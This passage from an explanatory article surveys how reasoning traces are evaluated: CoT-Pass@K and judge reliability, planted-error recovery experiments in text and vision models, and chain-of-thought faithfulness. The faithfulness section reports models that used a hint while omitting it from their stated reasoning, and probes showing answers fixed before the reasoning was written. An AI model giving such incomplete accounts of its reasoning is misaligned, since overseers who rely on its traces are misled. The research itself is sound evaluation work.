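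To calculate Pass@K, an evaluator samples *n* attempts at a question and counts the *c* with right answers. The estimate is

Pass@K = 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *K*) / (*n* choose *K*)

The fraction is the probability that *K* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. For CoT-Pass@K, a judge model reads the reasoning of every attempt with a correct answer, and the number it approves, *d*, replaces *c*.

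Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and four have the right answer, but the judge approves the reasoning in only one.

| | Pass@K (*c* = 4) | CoT-Pass@K (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1 | 4/8 = 50% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| *K* = 4 | 1 − 1/70 = 98.6% | 1 − 35/70 = 50% |

At *K* = 1, the two metrics differ by the share of attempts that combine a right answer with rejected reasoning. If GPT-4o's marks were used to judge the reasoning on MATH-500, thinking models would fall from 81.4% to about 69.6% and instruct models from 74.3% to about 69.0%, nearly eliminating the thinking models' lead. A joint metric can therefore greatly affect how models rank, but the result then depends heavily on the judge.

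Wen and colleagues introduced the metric to explain why a base model often catches up on Pass@K, when *K* is large, with the same model after training with rewards for right answers. They attribute many of the base model's successes to flawed reasoning. When they compared a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its base model on CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every value of *K*.

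The metric separates sound traces from flawed ones, which is different from separating repairs from guesses. Wen and colleagues require the reasoning to be logically accurate and complete. A strict judge would reject the baker trace with the explicit correction because it contains the false statement that 6 × 12 is 74. A lenient judge would accept it because the model withdrew that statement. Unless the judge's instructions specify how to treat corrected errors, a model that repairs its mistakes may score no better than one that guesses.

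The threshold for calling reasoning flawed matters just as much. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning in 10,734 traces from three small models and counted scores below 0.8 as flawed. By that standard, between 44% and 63% of the right answers on GSM8K rested on flawed reasoning, depending on the model. Under the human labels in *ProcessBench*, the share was 3.5% for solutions by other models. Different solvers may explain part of the gap, but it is wide enough to suggest that the two methods measure different things.

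Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether the judges in CoT-Pass@K detect bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions from two Qwen3.5 thinking models and made several altered copies of each. In one copy, they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer unchanged. Three judges then evaluated the originals and the copies.

| Judge | Accepts the original | Accepts the copy with a wrong number |
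|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, used by Wen and colleagues | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98% | 98% |

Judges can reasonably treat a stray digit as a typo if no later step uses it. That doesn't explain why acceptance also barely changed when the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and reattached the answer. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions only when the final answer was wrong, and they became more lenient again if the reasoning had been altered to agree with that answer. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted most wrong answers as well.

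These results raise doubts about the evidence Wen and colleagues offered for their judge, which included manual checks and agreement with larger models. As Taşaltı and colleagues point out, two judges that both rely on the final answer will agree without checking the reasoning. The manual checks are better evidence, but they don't show how the judge performs on the newer models' traces.

The average difference between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the current generation. Newer models may write sounder reasoning, but a judge that overlooks missing steps would also produce a small difference, because it approves nearly every trace with a right answer. An evaluator can check for this by damaging the reasoning in a few hundred correct solutions and measuring how far the acceptance rate falls. If it hardly falls, a small difference between the two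 metrics is weak evidence of how many right answers were lucky.

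## Planting errors to test recovery directly

When a model makes its own mistake and still answers correctly, an evaluator has to infer nearly everything about the recovery. The judge may have flagged a sound step, or the mistake may not have affected the answer. Models are also hard to compare fairly, because each makes different mistakes on different questions.

An experimenter can remove most of this doubt by planting an error. For example, the experimenter can take a trace in which a model solved the baker's problem correctly, change "6 × 12 = 72" to "6 × 12 = 74", delete everything after it and let the model continue. The experimenter then knows what the error is, where it is, and that carrying it forward gives 54. If the model still answers 52, it has somehow overcome the error. The experimenter can also test other models on the same error.

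### How to plant an error

1. Collect traces with right answers and keep only those with valid reasoning. An error that was already there could otherwise explain a wrong answer.
2. Change a value that the answer depends on, and work out what the answer would be if the model carried the new value forward. Discard the case if that answer is still right.
3. Delete the text after the change, and let the model continue from the altered text.
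4. Let the model continue from the same point in the unaltered text as well. Models sometimes fail from a sound start, and these runs show how often.
5. Check the final answers, then read the continuations that recovered to see how they did it.

The simplest score is the share of altered traces that end in the right answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) divide that share by the model's accuracy from unaltered traces, to account for problems it would have failed anyway. Ministral 3B, a small model, solved 80% of their problems from unaltered traces and 22% from traces with a planted arithmetic error, a ratio of 0.275.

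### Three experiments on word problems

Yee and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all of which predate thinking models. They used four sets of arithmetic word problems: MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K. For each model and dataset, they drew 300 problems that the model had solved correctly. A program then altered a number in the model's trace, usually by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3. They removed unsuitable cases by hand, which left between 196 and 295 in each condition.

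Three undergraduates sorted the recoveries by hand because the researchers could not build an accurate automatic annotator. Faithful recoveries included both explicit corrections and corrections made without comment. A recovery counted as unfaithful if the right value appeared with no visible source or if the model wrote something incoherent after the error.

In the first experiment, the researchers varied the size of the error by raising a value by either 1 or 101. They expected the larger error to be easier to notice. The percentages in this table and the next two are shares of all responses, averaged over the four datasets with equal weight, so some rows don't add up exactly.

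| Model | Error | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 76% | 55% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 64% | 3% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 89% | 16% | 73% |

All three models recovered more often from large errors. GPT-4 usually wrote out a correction, while Claude 3 Opus almost never did and typically went on to the right answer as if the wrong number were not there.

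The second experiment varied how strongly the context suggested there might be mistakes. In one condition, the researchers replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the text before the error, which made it look careless without changing the logic. In another, they left those characters unchanged but added an instruction to notice and fix any mistakes.

| Model | Context | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
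|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plain | 77% | 57% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Typos | 87% | 71% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | Instruction | 82% | 64% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Plain | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Typos | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Instruction | 75% | 15% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | Plain | 60% | 4% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | Typos | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | Instruction | 58% | 8% | 50% |

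The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence the text contained for the true value. A copying error changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or the earlier reasoning, such as changing the baker's 12 rolls per tray to 15, so the model can fix it by looking back. A calculation error changes a new result, such as 72, which the model must recompute. In a propagated error, the wrong result appears twice, so the text seems to confirm it: "6 × 12 = 74. The baker starts with 74 rolls."

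| Planted error (GPT-4) | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 97% | 66% | 31% |
| Calculation | 77% | 57% | 20% |
| Propagated calculation | 42% | 17% | 25% |

A single repetition of the wrong value cut GPT-4's recovery rate by 35 points, or almost half. Faithful recoveries fell by 40 points, but a slight average rise in unfaithful ones offset part of that drop. Unfaithful recoveries rose on ASDiv and SVAMP but fell on MultiArith and GSM8K.

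### Do explicit and silent recovery have separate causes?

Yee and colleagues take their reasoning from psychology and neuroscience. If a manipulation increases one behaviour but not another, the two probably have at least partly separate causes, because strengthening a single shared mechanism should increase both.

The two kinds of recovery moved in opposite directions most clearly in Claude 3 Opus. Typos raised its unfaithful recoveries by 34 points and slightly lowered its faithful ones, while the instruction to look for mistakes raised faithful recoveries by 12 points and lowered unfaithful ones by 4. But large errors increased both kinds in Llama 3, so the pattern is less regular than the researchers suggest when they write that factors which increased one kind decreased the other.

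Some of the divergence also follows from arithmetic. When GPT-4 recovers from 97% of large errors, faithful recoveries can increase only slightly unless unfaithful ones decrease.

A simpler explanation would also fit these results. A model might have a single way of recovering the right value and a separate tendency to write the correction down. Typos would then help Claude recover without making it mention the error, while the instruction would mainly make it mention the error. Under either explanation, the number of written corrections is a poor measure of the number of recoveries. An evaluator who counted only faithful recoveries would conclude that Claude 3 Opus got much worse at handling small errors when the text contained typos, although its overall recovery rate rose to 99%.

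### Planted errors in thinking models

Thinking models write much longer traces and often question their own steps, so one might expect them to do better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight thinking models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tests used 600 competition mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved.

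The researchers cut each trace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and made one of seven changes there. Three were adversarial: a wrong reasoning step, a false mathematical fact, and the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The last two were meant to be harmless: a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of everything the original model had written so far. The original model then continued each altered trace eight times and passed if at least five continuations were right.

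Most models passed nearly every time, even after a wrong step. They did worse when the change came early, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worst overall. When the researchers planted up to five wrong steps one after another, with reasoning in between, the two strongest models stayed above 99%.

They also had one model continue traces that another had begun. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, passed on 97.1% of the altered traces begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model passed on only 67.1% of those begun by QwQ-32B, slightly above the 65.3% for its own traces. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which had started it.

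Phan and colleagues got less reassuring results when they inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's thinking. For each question in GSM8K and MATH-500, they had GPT-5 write reasoning that contained an arithmetic error. They compared the conclusion of the model's thinking with its final answer. In three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the thinking reached the right conclusion in under 6% of GSM8K cases. In another 55% to 78%, the model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking but then gave the right final answer.

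The corresponding range on MATH-500 was 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B behaved differently and usually put the error right while it was still thinking.

| Qwen3-4B | Right by the end of thinking | Right only in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.7% | 20.1% |
| MATH-500 | 81.9% | 10.8% |

These categories don't quite match explicit and silent recovery, because a model can replace a wrong value during its thinking without mentioning the change. A wrong conclusion followed by a right answer is still a strong case of silent recovery.

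Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorized the answers, or had ignored the flawed thinking and solved the problem again. The pattern persisted on new problems that had never been public. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". With the question hidden, the model can't solve the problem from its original wording, but the thinking may restate enough of the problem for the model to solve it again.

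They also looked for a trace of the correction inside the models. For 1,000 questions, they averaged the models' internal activations during the final answer, once after sound thinking and once after flawed thinking from which the model had recovered. They call the difference between the two averages the critique vector. The words that matched it most closely included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". Adding the vector to a model's activations made the model better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made the model worse. This is better evidence of an internal error signal than the final answers alone, though it doesn't show that the signal is responsible for every silent recovery.

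The two studies differ partly in the position of the error. Phan and colleagues put it at the start, where von Recum and colleagues also found the most damage, and didn't limit the test to problems that every model could solve. Together, the results suggest that thinking models can usually recover from one inserted step in an otherwise sound trace, but are less reliable when the trace starts with an error.

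### The errors that are hardest to overcome

Aravindan and Kejriwal compared five kinds of change to partly solved GSM8K problems, using 13 models from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2. Each model completed 100 problems for each kind. The partial solutions came from the dataset, so the models were continuing someone else's work.

| Change to the partial solution | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy, altered |
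|---|---|---|
| An equation has the wrong result | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| A value switches to another unit | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| A false equation appears as the problem author's opinion | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Steps are missing | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant details appear between the steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Only the first change replaces a correct value with a false one. The supposed opinion of the problem's author appears beside the correct equation, and a unit change leaves the mathematics valid. Some questions also don't specify a unit, so Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with the unit-change result.

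Arithmetic errors hurt small models most. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. Large models could also be affected, as GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%. Unit changes hurt some larger models more than arithmetic errors did. Qwen3 235B lost 3 points to arithmetic errors and 7 to unit changes, although with 100 problems a gap that small could be chance.

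The models also handled the same mistake differently in their completions. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a planted value a typo and recalculated it. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes, then gave the right value without identifying which one had been wrong. GPT-4o mini continued from the wrong number.

Across these studies, the errors that are hardest to recover from are plausible in size, appear early and are consistent with later text. A value that is off by 101 stands out, and a miscopied number contradicts the question. When a small error in a new result is repeated once, little in the text indicates that the result is wrong.

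Training might help models overcome such errors. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) planted an error in the first step of solutions to competition math problems and trained Qwen3-4B to reach the right answer anyway. The errors included faulty calculations, such as a dropped term, and faulty reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. In one test problem, the planted step inverted the formula for a polygon's interior angle.

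On 100 new problems with a planted error, the model trained on both kinds of error got 24% right. A model trained the same way but without planted errors got 19%, and the untrained model got 20%. Both trained models scored 41% on problems without a planted error, so training on planted errors did not visibly reduce accuracy on those problems.

The benefit is uncertain, however, because the standard error of the 5-point difference is nearly 6 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. After training on flawed openings, a planted error still reduced the model's accuracy by about two-fifths. Training lasted only 150 steps and limited each continuation to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), so a longer run with a higher token limit might do better.

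### What recovery costs in length

A model that recovers may have to write more. Von Recum and colleagues found that inserting a wrong step made traces 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models they measured, not counting the inserted text.

Some of that increase comes from restarting the trace, since a correct step by another model also lengthened most traces. With that baseline subtracted, a wrong step added between 3 and 18 points.

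| Model | After a correct foreign step | After a wrong step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +13.8% | +32.2% | 18.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.3% | +8.8% | 9.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +4.6% | +20.0% | 15.4 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +5.7% | +9.0% | 3.3 |
| QwQ-32B | +8.0% | +16.4% | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +403.6% | +390.3% | −13.3 |

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is the exception. Its traces became about five times as long after every change except the noise and the paraphrase, which also had large effects, so the increase is little help in estimating how much extra reasoning repair requires.

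Irrelevant text lengthened traces more than false reasoning did. A paragraph from Wikipedia made traces at least 53% longer in every model, and 665% longer in the smallest. A wrong step is at least related to the problem, and a model can often reject it in a sentence or two.

Much of the extra text expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The share rose right after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, however, removed the doubtful phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style. Their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, and in seven of the nine models the traces became 22% to 62% shorter.

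Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but a direct test gives this only limited support. When they added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems, the pass rate rose by less than one point if the intervention was a wrong step, and by as much as 20 points if it was the opening of an unrelated trace. The word seems to help mainly when a model has lost track of the question, although the models already recovered from most wrong steps, which left little room for improvement there.

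### Going back to the last valid step

Planting an error shows whether a model can recover from it. A related method tests whether the model could have avoided a natural failure. The experimenter finds the first wrong step, deletes it and everything after it, and lets the model continue several times from the last valid step.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro identified the invalid steps, and people checked its labels. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. The model could therefore solve those problems from that point, and had failed because of the path it happened to take.

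That percentage depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of success from a given point, ten continuations will include at least one success 40% of the time, and fifty will do so 92% of the time. An average success rate would be easier to compare between studies.

The method also removes the error, so it can't measure recovery on its own. An evaluator could continue the trace from just before the mistake and from just after it. Suppose a model solves the baker's problem in 18 of 20 continuations that start before "6 × 12 = 74", but in only 6 of 20 that start after it. The model could usually solve the problem without the error, and the drop measures how much harm the error did. If the model had solved only 2 of the 20 that start before the error, a wrong answer after it would reveal little about the model's ability to recover.

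Zhu and colleagues also report that over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. This fits the finding that early planted errors do more damage, but the percentage probably exaggerates how early the failures occur. Failed traces were much longer than successful ones, and most of the extra length came after the error. A mistake at step 20 is halfway through a 40-step trace, but only 20% of the way through if the trace runs to 100 steps.

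The model was also less certain of its next words where failures began. The researchers used this uncertainty to decide when to try alternative continuations, including one starting with "Wait" and another with "Let me reconsider". But an evaluator can't treat uncertainty as proof of an error, because a model may also be uncertain before a difficult step it gets right.

### Did the steps produce the answer?

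A judge reading a trace can suspect post-hoc rationalization but can't establish it from the text. Testing for it requires changing a possible cause of the answer or examining the model's internals.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment of the first kind. Researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark pointing to one option. If the model switched to the hinted option when the hint was included, the hint had influenced its answer, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention it. According to TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

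Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Anthropic also found that the models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. The traces that omit it are incomplete because they give reasons for an answer but leave out something that led to it. But the experiment doesn't show that the models invented every step after choosing the answer.

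In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the model's eventual answer. They also cut traces short and made the model answer at once. For comparison, they had another language model read the partial trace and judge whether the trace had reached an answer.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. When asked about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction didn't change.

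On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes instead started near chance and improved gradually, at about the same pace as the reader of the trace. A natural interpretation is that the models worked out these answers as they wrote.

Finding an answer in the activations with a probe doesn't prove that the model used it. A probe near the end of a trace may simply detect what the model has already written, so only an early probe can suggest that a decision came before the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can decline to act. Through three-quarters of the trace, its probe predicted the decision hardly better than a method that used only the text. At the end, the probe's score jumped from at most 0.68 to 0.976, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

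Subbarao Kambhampati's group trained models to solve mazes by giving them wrong traces as training data, and the models still learned to find correct routes. In that setting, producing intermediate text helped or at least did no harm, even though the text didn't describe a valid solution. The result shows that this can happen, but a maze solver trained for one task is too different from a general language model to show that it usually does.

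A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* gave a good reply to the broadest conclusion people draw from this work, pointing out that using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. A problem with many dependent steps may be impossible to solve without writing them out. Even when the written steps narrow four options to two, an unmentioned hint can influence the choice between the remaining two.

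Experiments with planted errors support this reply. If the written steps had no effect on the answer, changing them wouldn't matter, but a wrong equation reduced Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22%. Repeating an error also made GPT-4 much more likely to accept it. The models must have used the altered text in many of these cases. When a model recovered silently, it may have relied on the text for some values and replaced others internally.

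Boppana and colleagues found similarly mixed evidence when models revise their reasoning. Backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realizations were about half as common per step in DeepSeek-R1's steadily confident MMLU traces as in the others. In a question about Python, the model first favoured an answer based on an older version of the language, then noticed the difference, and both its text and the probe's output changed. But revisions still appeared in roughly one in 50 steps of the steadily confident traces, and elsewhere they didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's output. A phrase such as "wait" is therefore evidence of real uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that the model changed its mind.

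### A planted error is not the model's own

The main weakness of planting errors is that models make different mistakes on their own. Yee and colleagues examined 74 natural GPT-4 failures on their word problems and found that only seven involved the kind of calculation error they had planted. Six more contained attempts to skip steps. Studying the rest would require different experiments, since changing a number can't imitate an error such as misunderstanding the question.

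A model may also detect that it did not write the text. In one trace, von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, and the original model's continuation began with "Wait" before it concluded that the step was right. An inserted error could therefore be easier for a model to catch than one of its own. It could also be harder to catch if the model treats the supplied text as reliable, as GPT-4o mini appeared to do.

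Selection matters even more, because experimenters usually plant errors in problems that the model can solve, whereas natural errors tend to occur where it lacks the knowledge or skill to do better. After a planted error on GSM8K, the DeepSeek-R1 models tested by Phan and colleagues reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of all runs. In ordinary runs whose thinking reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only 7% to 11% of the time.

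An experimenter can narrow this gap by planting errors that the model made itself. Starting from a sound partial trace, the experimenter samples the next step many times, keeps a version that contains a mistake, cuts the text just after the mistake, and lets the model continue 20 times. The wording is the model's own, and the other samples show how often it gets the step right. This works only for steps where the model sometimes errs, and two models will rarely make the same mistake, so the experimenter loses some of the control that made planting attractive.

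## Recovery from visual errors

A model can often catch an error in a text problem by rereading the question or repeating a calculation. When a vision-language model misreads a picture, it may have to look at the picture again. For example, if it reads a bar in a chart as 50 when the bar stops at 30, every later step can follow correctly from 50, leaving no contradiction in the trace. The model can also ignore the picture and answer from the wording of the question, so the trace may contain no visual claim for a judge to check.

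### One chart and four flawed traces

Suppose a bar chart shows a bakery's sales over four days. Each day has a dark bar for rolls and a light bar for loaves. The bars have no numbers on them, so the reader has to use the scale at the side.

| | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls (dark) | 20 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Loaves (light) | 15 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The question is on which day the bakery sold the most rolls, and the answer options are the four days. All of these traces end with the correct answer.

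| Flaw | What the model does | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Visual hallucination | Reads a label that isn't there | "The label above Saturday's dark bar says 60, the highest of the four. Saturday." |
| Visual neglect | Misses the legend | "Adding the two bars for each day gives 35, 50, 75 and 35. Saturday." |
| Language bias | Relies on general knowledge of bakeries | "Bakeries are busiest on Saturdays. Saturday." |
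| Misreading, then correction | Reads a value wrongly and checks it | "Friday's dark bar reaches 50, so Friday. Looking at the scale again, it stops at 30. Saturday." |

Only the last model had to correct its error to reach the right answer, Saturday. The other three errors lead to Saturday even if the model carries them forward, because they happen not to change the answer on this chart. But if a judge marks a failure in each trace, all four count equally as recoveries.

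Redrawing the chart would separate them. If Friday's dark bar rises to 50 and the other bars stay the same, the right answer becomes Friday. The model that adds both bars still chooses Saturday, because it gets 70 for Friday and 75 for Saturday. The model that relies on what it knows about bakeries also chooses Saturday. Changing the picture can therefore reveal when a correct answer followed a visual error, just as removing the answer options can reveal when one was a guess.

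### How often visual errors ended in right answers

Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the visual claims in each of 7,000 image traces were accurate. Answers were right 87.8% of the time when the claims were accurate and 26.9% of the time when they were not. The gap was widest on VisualPuzzles (72 points) and narrowest on MMMU (45 points), where a model also needs specialist knowledge. Whether a trace mentioned something specific in the picture made almost no difference. Answers were right 52.6% of the time when it did and 55.9% when it did not.

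The 26.9% of correct answers on these benchmarks amounts to about 1,070 traces. Some of them may have contained no visual claims, since the definition doesn't specify how to mark such traces.

Nyandwi and colleagues also compared thinking and instruct models on two of the visual failure modes. The last row for each mode is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
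| Traces with visual neglect | 36.0% | 47.4% |
| Of these, right answers | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Neglect and a wrong answer, per 100 traces | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| Traces with visual hallucination | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Of these, right answers | 20.8% | 12.1% |
| Hallucination and a wrong answer, per 100 traces | 19.6 | 15.8 |

The recovery rates on their own would mislead. Thinking models recovered less often from neglect, yet fewer of their traces combined neglect with a wrong answer, because they overlooked less to begin with. They recovered more often from hallucination, but they hallucinated so much more that they still had more wrong answers of that kind. (The paper's separate figures for each benchmark put neglect in instruct models at about 46%, slightly lower than the published 47.4%, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

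Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that models examine the picture more actively in longer traces but also have more chances to say something false about it. They also conclude that thinking models often avoid neglect instead of repairing it. Neglect may be harder to repair than hallucination partly because an overlooked detail, such as a legend, leaves nothing in the trace to prompt a second look, while a hallucinated statement is there for the model to contradict later.

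The thinking models' lower rate of recovery from neglect may also reflect their larger share of neglected traces from VisualPuzzles, where flawed traces seldom end correctly. Neglect was less common in thinking models than in instruct models on MathVista (20.0% against 36.6%) and MMMU (30.6% against 43.5%), but about as common on VisualPuzzles (55.3% against 57.0%). VisualPuzzles therefore supplied 54% of the thinking models' neglected traces and 43% of the instruct models'. If both groups had recovered from neglect at the average overall rate for each benchmark, this difference in mix alone would have put thinking models about 3 points behind, compared with the 5 points observed.

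If the traces were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points for the 5-point neglect gap and about 4 points for the 9-point hallucination gap. But the models may tend to fail on the same questions, and allowing for that could nearly double both margins. The hallucination gap would still exceed its margin, but the neglect gap might not.

Language bias was rarer, appearing in roughly 12% of thinking traces and 15% of instruct traces. Of the traces marked with it, 35.0% ended in the right answer, about twice the rate for either neglect or hallucination. A model that answers from the wording will be right whenever the wording points to the right option, as it does in the bakery question, so the high rate may reflect the questions more than the models' ability to recover.

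Nyandwi and colleagues repeated their within-question comparison on MathVista, using two 4-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language models. Self-correction was associated with a 15-point advantage in the thinking model and a 6-point advantage in the instruct model, both smaller than the corresponding figures on MATH-500. The self-correction mark covers corrections of any kind, so the comparison can't show how many involved the picture.

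### Did the judge see the picture?

All these figures depend on GPT-4o having compared the traces with the pictures, and the paper doesn't establish that it did. The list of inputs doesn't include the picture, and the printed prompt for image traces has a question about whether visual claims are accurate but no reference to an attached image. GPT-4o can read images, so the researchers may have attached the picture without saying so. Their code should show whether they did, since it has to specify what each request contained.

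A judge without the picture could still detect some visual failures, such as a trace that contradicts itself or relies on a stereotype, but it could not detect that Saturday's bar has no label. With only the text and the answer key, it would be especially prone to answer leakage. Its marks for visual accuracy would then partly reflect whether the answer was right, which would widen the gap between 87.8% and 26.9%. It would also miss many hallucinations in right-answer traces and so underestimate recovery from them.

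The marks are also inconsistent with one another. Under the written definitions, a trace is free of visual hallucination only if all its visual claims are accurate. GPT-4o did not mark the visual claims as accurate in 3,968 traces, but it marked hallucination in only 1,531. At most 1,421 traces contained no specific reference to the picture. So at least 1,016 traces referred specifically to the picture and failed the accuracy test but were not marked for hallucination.

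Wrong counts and positions may account for many of these. The definition of accurate claims explicitly excludes them, while the definition of hallucination covers objects, colours, text and features that don't exist, so a miscounted row of windows is more clearly an inaccuracy than a hallucination. The taxonomy for text traces has a mark for misread values, but the one for image traces does not, so a misread bar might be marked as a hallucination, neglect, a logical failure or nothing. The recovery rate depends on which measure is used. Of the traces that failed the accuracy test, 26.9% ended correctly, compared with 17.6% of those marked for hallucination.

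Another label, "visual input necessary", could have helped identify questions that a model can answer from the text. But the prompt explains the label by asking whether the question could be answered *without* the image. A judge that answers yes should mark the label false, and could easily mark it true by mistake.

Anyone with the traces could test whether the judge uses the picture by having it label a few hundred of them three times, with the right picture, with no picture and with a picture from another question. A judge that uses the picture should change many of its visual marks when the picture is wrong. If the marks hardly change, they come from the text and the answer key. Right-answer and wrong-answer traces should be compared separately, because the answer key biases a judge that doesn't use the picture differently in each case.

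### Checking what the model saw and what it inferred

A mark for the whole trace can't show whether a model misread the picture or reasoned badly from a correct reading. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, separate the two by grading each sentence. In their terms, a perception step claims to report something in the image, and a reasoning step works from facts already stated. Their procedure is as follows:

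1. The judge, a vision-language model that sees the image, first writes a detailed description of it.
2. The judge divides the trace into steps and labels each as perception or reasoning.
3. It checks each perception step against the image and marks it faithful or unfaithful. Reasoning steps get no such mark, because they make no claim about the image.

The resulting measure, the unfaithful perception rate, is the number of unfaithful perception steps divided by the total number of perception steps. It is a failure rate and does not take the final answer into account.

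To test the judges, two people annotated traces for 300 questions about mathematics, science and natural images. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and treated values above 0.6 as acceptable.

| Judge | Telling perception from reasoning | Checking perception against the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
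| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The stronger judges were very good at sorting the steps, which they can do from the text, but only acceptable at checking them against the image. Writing a description first raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on the second task from 0.66 to 0.69, and also asking it to explain its marks lowered agreement to 0.65. These differences are small and don't suggest that a more elaborate prompt would solve the problem. Even a judge given the image will therefore make a fair number of mistakes about visual errors.

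The reasoning steps still need checking against their premises, as in text-only traces. In the bakery example, "Friday's bar reaches 50" would fail the visual check, but "so Friday" would pass the logical check because it follows from that wrong value.

*TRACE* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2026) splits each problem into sub-questions instead of splitting the reasoning trace. A language model writes the sub-questions and records which ones require the picture and which depend on earlier answers. In one problem, the tested model must find the tangent of an angle in a triangle drawn on a square grid. The first three sub-questions are about the coordinates of the corners, which the model reads from the picture, and the next two are about slopes, which it calculates from the coordinates. The model works through the sub-questions several times, and the researchers measure how often its attempts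 agree.

In the triangle problem, the attempts differed on two of the three corners, and so on the slopes. The links between sub-questions show that the differences began with reading the grid. In another example, GPT-4.1 was asked which labelled points were the foci of a planet's elliptical orbit. It answered B and C on one attempt and A and C on another.

Agreement was higher when the final answer was right. On the mathematics, physics and chemistry questions in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.907 on attempts with right answers and 0.787 on attempts with wrong ones. But agreement is a poor substitute for checking the picture, because a model that misreads a bar as 50 every time still has perfect agreement.

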